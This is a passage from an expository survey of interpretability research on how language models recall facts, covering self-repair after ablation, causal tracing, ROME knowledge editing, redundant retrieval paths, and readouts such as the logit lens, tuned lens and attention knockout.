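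McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 compensated by contributing more to the answer than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLPs also compensated. They lowered the logit of the most likely answer in the intact model, but lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed.

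The two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. If a layer there adds 1.0 to the logit of "Seattle", removing it might lower that logit by only 0.3. At every layer after 13, compensation was incomplete on average. Its source shifted with depth from other attention layers to the MLPs, which accounted for almost all of it at layer 23.

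This model had such backups even though its developers trained it without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suggested that dropout causes the backups. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent may sometimes break components during training and so favour networks that still work without them.

### The size and causes of self-repair

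The Hydra effect is a form of self-repair, in which later computation compensates for an ablated component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair on general text after ablating individual heads. They measure it by subtracting the ablation's direct effect from its total effect. If the direct effect of removing a head would lower the correct token's logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

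"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that several model families compensate for the removal of an attention head, but the share of the head's effect that they restore varies. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens, many heads were partly repaired on average. On individual tokens, the compensation for the same head ranged from negligible to more than the head had contributed, in which case removing it improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, there was no clear relation between those effects and the loss from ablation.

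Part of the compensation comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream. The new factor S′ is then smaller, and every remaining contribution grows by the ratio S/S′:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · clean logit + (S/S′) · direct effect

Suppose the clean logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 (invented numbers). The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets over half of the head's direct effect, without any change in the output of later heads or MLPs. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, across many layers, normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation can change the scale so much that removing a helpful head raises the correct logit,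 so they recommend avoiding it or freezing the normalisation during ablation.

The rest comes from attention and MLPs. For example, a head might add x to a logit while a later neuron that depends on it subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In this case, the drop is small because the ablation removes an opposing effect that was already there, not because another component replaces the head. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the last MLP layer, though different prompts involved different ones.

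Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this holds for self-repair generally. They gave four language models statements like those in Meng and colleagues' dataset and asked whether each was true or false. They paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on its answer.

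Earlier studies had compared a component present with the same component removed. Two points can't distinguish a backup that becomes active only after a loss from a component that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the core neuron's activation in steps. On their scale, λ = 1 is its normal value, λ = −1 is its value on the paired statement, and λ = 0 lies halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

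E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

For example, if own_r = 1 and γ_r = −3, the component opposes the correct verdict by 2 in the normal run, supports it by 1 at the midpoint, and supports it by 4 after a full swap. A backup that became active only after a failure would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

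The same scale shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a core neuron outputs 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting its output to 0 goes past the value for the false statement and corresponds to λ = −2, so the experimenter has added stronger evidence for the wrong verdict than the false statement provides. With another pair of statements, the same ablation would give a different λ.

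Ahmad and colleagues' evidence covers one task and one answer position, and they chose the later components because the weights linked them to words about truth or falsity. They also tested IOI in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach each followed a line with a negative slope, leaving three unexplained. Their estimate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping one activation for another need not shorten the residual stream.

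Components often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, these vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, which still has backup heads, so correction between adjacent layers can't account for all self-repair.

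When a model loses retrieval heads, a drop in copy suppression can help make up for the loss, but only until no suppression is left. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads' response grew, while the heads that suppress copying weakened until almost none of their suppression remained.

For factual recall, a small loss after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component did nothing in the normal run. However, according to Rushing and Nanda, components vary so much in importance that partial repair rarely hides the most important ones, though it can put borderline cases on the wrong side of a threshold.

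### Ruling out general damage

A large loss is also ambiguous, because the ablation may have damaged much more than one fact. As with any intervention, only tests on other prompts can show whether the effect is causally specific. Control tasks are more informative when the intact model performs them well, since accuracy near chance has little room to fall.

Another control is to remove different heads that cause similar damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary IOI heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups, and the AUC fell from about 0.94 to 0.40. The severity of the ablation therefore couldn't explain the backups' response, which depended on which heads were missing.

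Teplica and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce the model's uncertainty. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. To measure uncertainty, they had each model answer every question 32 times and trained a probe on the final-layer state to predict how often the model would be right. They then intervened in each model and checked whether its answers and the probe's output changed together.

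In causal tracing on 100 factual questions, recovery of the probe's confidence usually predicted recovery of the correct answer well, with R² above 0.6 in most cases. When the researchers set the output of one attention or MLP layer to zero, the layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for confidence. This relation was weaker (median R² of 0.33), but it was stronger than under a random reassignment of layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Large models often withstand the loss of a single layer, so the researchers also removed random groups of layers and estimated each layer's effect by regression. The two sets of estimates correlated more than expected by chance in all but one case.

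Teplica and colleagues conclude that factual answers and uncertainty come from largely the same parts of the network. Some overlap was inevitable, because both the answer and the confidence depend on which subject the question names, so restoring the subject should help both. The probe also takes as input the state from which the model predicts its next token, so an ablation that scrambles this state will disturb both measurements. They acknowledge that setting an early or late MLP to zero can damage language in general. However, their tracing showed that attention often carried the two kinds of information to the last position in different layers. When the answer was "Google" and the question contained that word, restoring the word's state raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer.

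Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for a much smaller target and found a clear separation. Their models judged whether short arguments were valid. One invalid example starts from a pink desk and the rule that the desk is pink if it is cool, and concludes that it is cool. At one layer, the researchers searched for a few directions that could support this task alone. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions and μ is the average state on neutral text, the two interventions are

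keep only the subspace: h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

remove only the subspace: h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

The second is mean ablation restricted to a few directions: two out of 4,096 at layer 22 in Qwen3-8B, and one at layer 21 in Gemma-4-12B. Removing them lowered average accuracy on the arguments from 0.99 to 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy fell similarly on new phrasings and on arguments built from invented words. Performance on factual questions, memory for word lists, multiplication and the prediction of ordinary text barely changed. Keeping only these directions preserved performance on the logic task, but the other abilities collapsed.

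Response format was a possible confound because the models answered "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, and an ablation might have removed their ability to choose between those digits. Most control tasks used the same digits, and the researchers also ran identical factual questions with the labels "A" and "B". At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the logic subspace reduced accuracy to zero on factual questions with digit labels but left it intact on the versions with letters, so the subspace at that depth was carrying the response. The middle layers didn't show this problem.

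The name "logic subspace" may still be too strong. A single direction can hold only one number at each token position, and in both models the subspace lies near the layer where a probe can first decode whether the argument is valid. The subspace could contain just the verdict, while the inference happens earlier and elsewhere. If so, removing it would leave the models guessing on the task without affecting anything else, which matches the observed results. The one control that required several steps of deduction gave a mixed result, since performance changed both when the subspace was removed and when only the subspace was kept. Qwen's accuracy on that control was only 0.736 before any intervention.

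The studies of uncertainty and logic reach different conclusions about whether abilities can be separated, largely because they remove parts of different sizes. Removing a whole layer's output affects every direction the layer writes to, so abilities that use separate directions can look inseparable. For uncertainty, a closer comparison would be to search for a few directions whose removal changes the model's confidence but not its factual answers.

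## Does a strong causal effect show where a fact is stored?

Causal tracing acts on hidden states, which a model computes anew for each prompt. Whatever lets the model produce "Seattle" every time must be in its weights, so causal tracing alone doesn't show where the fact is stored. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs, which causal tracing had implicated in recall, store facts in their weights. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, it should be possible to change a stored fact by rewriting a single MLP.

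### Writing a new fact into one MLP

The last step of an MLP multiplies its neuron activations by the matrix W_out. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory, in which a vector of activations k is a key and W_out k is the value that the MLP returns for it. (These keys are unrelated to the ones in attention.) Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, makes the memory return a new value for one key. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

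1. Find the key. The experimenter runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", and averages the neuron activations at "Needle" in the chosen layer. The average is k\*.
2. Find the value. Gradient descent searches for an MLP output v\* at "Needle" that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. No weights change in this step.
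3. Change the weights, so that the MLP returns v\* whenever it receives k\*:

Ŵ = W_out + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W_out k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that return v\* for k\*, this one disturbs the existing pairs of keys and values least, measured by squared error. The change has rank one because it is the product of a single column and a single row. Multiplying Ŵ by some other key k shows what happens to the rest of the memory:

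Ŵk = W_out k + s(k) · (v\* − W_out k\*), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

For k\* itself, s is 1 and the output is v\*. If the key for another tower has an s of 0.03 (an invented number), the MLP's output for that tower shifts by 3% of the change made for the Space Needle. The edit is therefore specific to the Space Needle to the extent that other subjects' keys differ from k\*.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that they built for the purpose. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether the true object remained more probable for neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle. On 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL, ROME passed these checks 100.0%, 96.4% and 75.4% of the time, respectively, for a harmonic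 mean of 89.2. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 65.1. It inserted the new fact just as reliably, but passed only 40.4% of the checks on neighbouring subjects, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model. Limiting how far fine-tuning could move each weight improved the results for neighbouring subjects, but the model then gave the new object a higher probability on only 48.7% of the reworded prompts.

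Meng and colleagues also varied the token and layer at which they made the edit. ROME worked best at the last subject token, and its edits generalised best around layer 18 of 48, close to the peak in the causal traces. They concluded that they accurately understood both where and how GPT-2 XL stores facts. However, ROME inserts something narrower than a fact in the everyday sense. They point out that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that changing both takes two edits.

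### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

The match between traces and edits is a match between averages. Both curves can peak in the middle layers even if, for any particular fact, the layer with the largest tracing effect is no better a place to edit than its neighbours. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two measurements for each of their 652 facts in GPT-J. As the tracing effect for a layer, they took the largest effect at any token. Then they used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers between 1 and 28, and scored the result:

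rewrite score = (P_after[false object] − P_before[false object]) / (1 − P_before[false object])

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from .02 to .51, the score is .49 / .98 = .5.

If tracing located the stored fact, edits should succeed more often where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

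Those last figures are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME hardly ever failed. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% everywhere except layer 28, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for measures with more room to vary. For paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the prompt, its paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, the relation with tracing was slightly negative at most layers. They also found no link when they located facts by zero ablation, or when they kept only the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

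They then tried to restore the link by making the editing task more like causal tracing. They tested five tasks with four methods: ROME, a variant called MEMIT that spreads its change over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one or five layers.

| Editing task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Raise the probability of a false object | 0.2 points |
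| Tracing reversal | Raise the probability of the answer given for a noisy subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of the true object | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of the true object | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Raise the probability of the true object for a noisy subject | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has the same input and goal as causal tracing. It produced the strongest relation, but only with fine-tuning; with ROME, tracing added 0.3 points. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose one.

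Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact, but they argue that where to change the weights is a separate question. If they are right, a successful edit can't confirm a claim about where the fact is stored, although Meng and colleagues and many others had used edits that way.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

The second step of ROME suggests an answer, because gradient descent can settle on any vector that makes the rest of the model output "Paris", including one that outweighs what other layers contribute towards "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that accumulates over five or ten others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, a claim for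 which they cite a study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues (2021). Meng and colleagues had cited the same study for nearly the opposite claim, that reordering layers changes little.

A more detailed mechanism comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied patches that replace an MLP's neuron activations along only one direction, u. If a is the vector of activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and a′ the one for "The Colosseum is in", the patch is

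a → a + (u·a′ − u·a) u

Suppose u = (d + e)/√2, where d and e are perpendicular directions of length one. To use invented numbers, the activation along d is 0 for the Eiffel Tower and 4 for the Colosseum, but W_out maps d to zero, so this difference never leaves the MLP. The activation along e is 0 for both buildings, but any activity there would push the model towards "Rome". The patch then adds 2d + 2e. W_out discards 2d and passes on 2e, so the model may answer "Rome", even though this MLP passes on no difference between the two buildings in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. Directions like d are common because an MLP has many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so W_out typically discards at least three quarters of the MLP's dimensions.

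Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find such patches in GPT-2 XL, and many of them changed the model's answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that W_out discards. Replacing the MLP's entire activation, which should transfer any fact the MLP contributes, did almost nothing. They also showed that a similar intervention on one direction closely imitates ROME in layers 20 to 35, and that the imitation fails without the discarded part. ROME could therefore succeed in a layer that plays no role in recalling the fact. However, the imitation is approximate, and they compared it with ROME only by rewrite score and by how much each disturbed the MLP's output overall. Their argument removes a reason to believe that an edited layer holds the fact, but it doesn't show that the layer doesn't hold it.

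The same problem arises with attention heads and with behaviours broader than recalling a fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined earlier work that had located truthfulness in 16 of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B. The original method shifts each head's output along a direction computed from truthful and untruthful answers, and with it those 16 heads steered the model far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets of 16 often did as well as the chosen heads, and about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. When they trained edits on 24 randomly selected single heads, five did as well as training all the heads, though probing had not identified any of those five as informative about truthfulness. The original advantage of the 16 heads therefore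 seems to have come from the weakness of the edit. Truthfulness is a broad habit rather than a single fact, but ROME also optimises its edits, so the same doubt applies to it.

### Several paths to the same fact

These results do not show how an unedited model recalls a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process the subject before the model can answer. For example, the model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They first copied the subject's state after a given layer into all higher layers, which prevented further processing at that position. They took the lowest layer at which the model still answered "German" as the end of the processing path.

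They then searched below it for layers the model could skip. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Merkel and saved the states for Gates. Starting from Merkel's embedding, they jumped over as many layers as possible. They gave the skipped layers the states for Gates and passed Merkel's latest state directly to the next layer on the path. If the answer remained "German", they accepted the jump and searched for the next one. In their illustration, a jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails, but a jump to layer 4 succeeds, and the next jump reaches layer 8. To find an alternative path, they repeated the search without fixing the path's end in advance.

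Each model received 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. Layers count from 0, and path lengths include the embedding.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
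| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Most primary paths in Qwen involve skipping, but two thirds of those in LLaMA are unbroken. Redundancy is more consistent between the models, and both have a second working path for about four facts in five. For roughly a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. Their search was greedy and produced at most two paths per fact, so there may be many more.

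It is less clear whether a model ever uses the alternative paths, because the experiment feeds layers inputs that they would not normally receive, such as a bare embedding halfway up the network. Hochman and colleagues say the deeper paths may be remnants of training that play no part in an ordinary run. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. In LLaMA, they ended at layer 13.93 on average when the skipped layers received the states for Gates, and at layer 17.73 when those layers received Merkel's latest state instead. The length and depth of the primary paths barely changed.

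Hochman and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing disagree because an edit works at any necessary stage of the path, whether or not the knowledge is located there. This may explain some successful edits, but it fits less well with ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J. Almost every layer would have to be a necessary stage, which is hard to reconcile with paths that finish early.

### What redundancy does to a heat map

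A causal tracing heat map assigns one number to each layer, whereas a path is a set of layers that work together. Suppose recall depends on the MLPs in layers 2, 4 and 8, and that restoring one of them recovers 5% of the lost probability, two recover 20%, and all three recover everything (invented numbers). An experimenter who restores five layers at a time would see this:

| Centre of the window | Layers restored | Path layers among them | Recovery |
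|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 6 | 2 and 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 and 8 | 20% |
| 8 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 5% |

Layer 6 plays no part in recalling this fact but looks four times as important as layer 8, which is essential. No five-layer window covers the whole path, so the map never shows that the three MLPs are jointly sufficient. Restoring one layer at a time would remove the false peak at layer 6, but would leave three faint spots that are easy to mistake for noise.

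A low value for a single hidden state is also ambiguous. The state at the end of the primary path was not enough to produce the answer in 44.5% of the prompts in LLaMA and 56.05% in Qwen when Hochman and colleagues replaced all the earlier subject states with those of another subject. The computation at later words apparently also used those earlier states. A state can therefore be part of the normal computation and still recover little when restored alone.

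### What localisation still supports

Tracing still provides evidence about the flow of information. Hase and colleagues accept that it revealed the role of early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. Hochman and colleagues found consistent evidence without relying on noise. In their locking experiment, further processing at the subject usually became unnecessary within the first quarter of the layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports a related result for models that take images as well as text. Copying MLP activations into such a model from the language model it was built on improved its factual recall most when the activations came from early layers. All these results concern when and at which position the subject's attributes become available, and they are compatible with weights in many layers contributing to one fact.

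Location may still matter for editing if researchers look for something other than an effect on the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree with Hase's group that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that editing the components it identified often worked no better than updating the whole model. They suspected that methods which score components by their effect on the answer tend to pick out the parts that extract a fact and put it into words, rather than the parts that look it up. To find the lookup parts, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so there they selected the MLPs that contributed most to the answer through the extracting components.

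Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, training the models to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, which the editing data did not include, edits to the lookup MLPs outperformed edits to the other selections by more than 40 percentage points. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Hase and colleagues had not included tests of this kind, and an edit that overrides a fact without removing it could score well on the tests they used.

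The advantage was much smaller when Guo and colleagues changed, for example, every basketball player's sport to golf. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever parts they had edited, so the retraining test couldn't distinguish between the methods. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models gave the athletes' new sport when prompted, but probes on the early layers could still identify the original one almost every time.

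## What can be read from the hidden states that matter?

Causal tracing found influential states at both the last subject token, "Needle", and the last prompt token, "of". A good readout should give different results at the two. The model has to predict "Seattle" at "of", so the readout should show that word at some layer. The word after "Needle" is "is", so the state there may hold a great deal of information about the tower even if the readout doesn't rank "Seattle" above other words.

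### The logit lens, the tuned lens and the linear probe

For the state at position i after layer l, the logit lens returns these probabilities:

logit lens: p = softmax(W_U · LN(h_i(l)))

The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, traces the method to an anonymous 2020 blog post. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain that the formula leaves out everything the later layers would add to the state.

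Omitting the later layers does little harm if they only refine a prediction that is already in the final format. It does more harm if they add the same large vector to the hidden state on every prompt, or if the model represents the same information along different directions at different depths.

The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2, where its predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one, but much less well for several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often just the input word. The logit lens is also biased, giving some words too much probability on average and others too little. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap between its average probabilities and those of the final layer was 4 to 5 bits, whereas the gap between the final outputs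 of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size was 0.0068 bits. If the logit lens doesn't return "Seattle", the state doesn't yet line up with the unembedding vector for "Seattle", but it may still contain the city in another form.

The tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer:

tuned lens: p = softmax(W_U · LN(A_l · h_i(l) + b_l))

The vector b_l approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix A_l converts the directions used at layer l into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues trained both on ordinary text to match the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model doesn't know. The lens gave sensible predictions in the GPT-Neo layers where the logit lens failed, and its bias was much lower.

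They also tested whether the tuned lens responds to the same features as the model. They searched for the directions that most changed the lens's output when replaced by an average value, then replaced the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a strong effect on the lens but a weak one on the model. However, directions that barely affected the lens's output still changed the model's output slightly. The tuned lens therefore mostly reads features that the model uses, but it can miss some of them.

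The tuned lens is trained to predict the next word, so the meaning of a failure depends on the position. At "Needle" it learns to extract "is", so the absence of "Seattle" from its output there means little. At "of", where the next word is "Seattle", a failure is more informative. It suggests that no translation of this simple kind, learned from general text, recovers the answer from that layer.

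A linear probe doesn't use the unembedding at all:

linear probe: p(label k) = softmax_k(w_k · h_i(l) + c_k)

The researcher trains the probe's weights w_k and constants c_k on labelled states. The probe can work only if a weighted sum of the state's coordinates can separate the labels. If it fails, the information may be missing or not linearly encoded, or there may have been too few examples. Belinkov warned that even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

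### Blocking attention between two positions

Geva and colleagues used the logit lens together with an intervention called attention knockout, which shows when the last position needs information from elsewhere. To stop position r from reading position c, they set the attention score between them to minus infinity in every head of a layer:

score_rc → −∞, so that A_rc = 0

The causal mask hides later positions in the same way. Softmax still makes the remaining weights sum to one, so the head reads more from the other positions. The subject's embeddings stay clean, and blocking the last position removes only the connection, leaving the states at "Needle" unchanged. Unlike causal tracing, knockout finds the layers at which information travels to the last position.

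Geva and colleagues blocked attention in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could pass in the layer before. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60% when the last position couldn't attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and by 35% to 45% when it couldn't attend to the other words of the prompt in lower layers. Blocking the other words had its effect at lower layers than blocking the subject, including in prompts that put the relation before the subject.

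From these and further experiments, they derived an account of recall in three steps:

1. Subject enrichment. Early layers add information about the subject to the state at the last subject token.
2. Relation propagation. Attention carries information about the relation to the last prompt token.
3. Attribute extraction. In higher layers, attention at the last prompt token uses the relation to draw the matching attribute from the subject state.

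Knockout supports the order of the last two steps. It doesn't show what the subject state holds by the time attention reads it.

### Related words at the last subject token

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject state. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". At layer 22 of GPT-J, the top words for the American football player Joe Montana included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football".

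They then measured how common such results were. For each subject s, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about it and removed common words and word fragments, which left a set of related tokens A_s. The attributes rate is the share of the state's 50 top tokens that belong to this set:

attributes rate = |top 50 tokens ∩ A_s| / 50

At the last subject token, the rate rose from layer to layer and came close to 50%. In the middle and upper layers, the rate at this token was far higher than at the first subject token, the word after the subject, or the end of the prompt. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Some names contain a more informative token, and the best single token in each name scored 19.3% and 28.6% on average. But most of the related words appear only after the model has processed the name.

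The early MLPs supply most of the subject's attributes that can be read from the hidden state at its last token. Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at that token to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. Zero ablation can cause general damage, but that would not easily explain such a large difference between MLPs and attention.

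These results are strong evidence against any general claim that influential states cannot be read. The logit lens has no trained parts and needs no labels, yet it returns dozens of relevant words from a state that the answer depends on. A reader who saw only those words could often guess the subject, or at least its field.

The words read from the subject state are less useful for explaining one particular answer. When attention later extracted an attribute, that attribute's rank in the subject state averaged 999.5. This is still in the top 2% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but well outside the 50 words that the researchers counted. A few very large rank numbers may have raised the average. The measure is also lenient, because it counts any uncommon word from a paragraph about the subject, whatever the connection. Some words in the readout are also wrong. For Sukarno, the first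 president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL produced "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is an approximation, especially in early layers. Part of the rise could therefore come from the logit lens working better in later layers. They doubt this explains the whole trend, since the rate was low at the embeddings and kept rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is best.

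### Extraction at the last prompt token

Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector that each attention layer adds at the end of the prompt, rather than to the whole state. They counted an extraction event if the top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced such an event for 68.2% of the prompts, and at least one MLP layer did for 31.3%.

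The extraction events depended on both the subject and the other words in the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the figure for attention layers from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it to 31.5%. When the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the figure was 44.4%. The states at these two positions therefore account for much of the extraction, but the model also uses other states.

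Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers replaced the subject states fed to later attention layers with states from the embeddings or an early layer, the extraction rate dropped by up to half. Replacing the states at other positions had a weaker effect, so those states seem to be ready at earlier layers.

Some heads seem to store facts in their weights. Geva and colleagues found that for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, there was a head whose matrix W_O W_V maps the embedding of one of the subject's tokens to the answer, as one of its ten strongest outputs. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. This is another reason to doubt that a fact is stored only in the MLPs. The match is approximate because the heads receive processed states in a real run rather than bare embeddings.

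For nearly a third of the prompts, the model answered correctly even though no attention layer ranked the answer first. Evidently, the answer doesn't have to come from a single component.

### Answers assembled from partial contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined how such contributions combine. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations in Pythia-2.8b, and they read what each component adds at the last prompt token. For attention heads, they also separated the contributions by the position from which the information came:

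logits from position j through one head = W_U · (A_Tj · W_O W_V · h_j(l−1))

Here T is again the last position, with the normalisation held fixed. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the formula separates what a head draws from "Colosseum" from what it draws from "country of". Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution:

| Component | Reads mainly from | Words it promotes | Share of the answer's logit |
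|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The subject | Attributes of the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome" | 18% |
| Relation heads | The relation | Many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain" | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both kinds, usually favouring the right answer | 27% |
| MLPs | The state at the last position | Many possible answers | 30% |

The shares exclude several components that lowered the answer's logit. "Italy" has the highest logit because it is both an attribute of the Colosseum and a country, so every source raises it, while only some sources raise "Rome" or "Spain".

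Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score of every even number, another adds 1 to the score of every multiple of 3, and a constant lowers every score by 1.5. The number 6 scores 0.5, while 3 and 4 each score −0.5 and 5 scores −1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

Subject heads often promote attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. A head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt is about his country. This differs from the third step described by Geva and colleagues, in which the relation guides what attention extracts. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an intelligible way, and all of them concerned countries.

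In Pythia-2.8b, relation heads mostly ignored the subject. Replacing the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs from a prompt about a different subject left the model's average performance about the same. But in the larger Pythia-6.9b, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. Blocking the relation words from attending to the subject removed this preference, so information about the player had already moved to the relation words. The division between subject and relation heads may be less clear in larger models.

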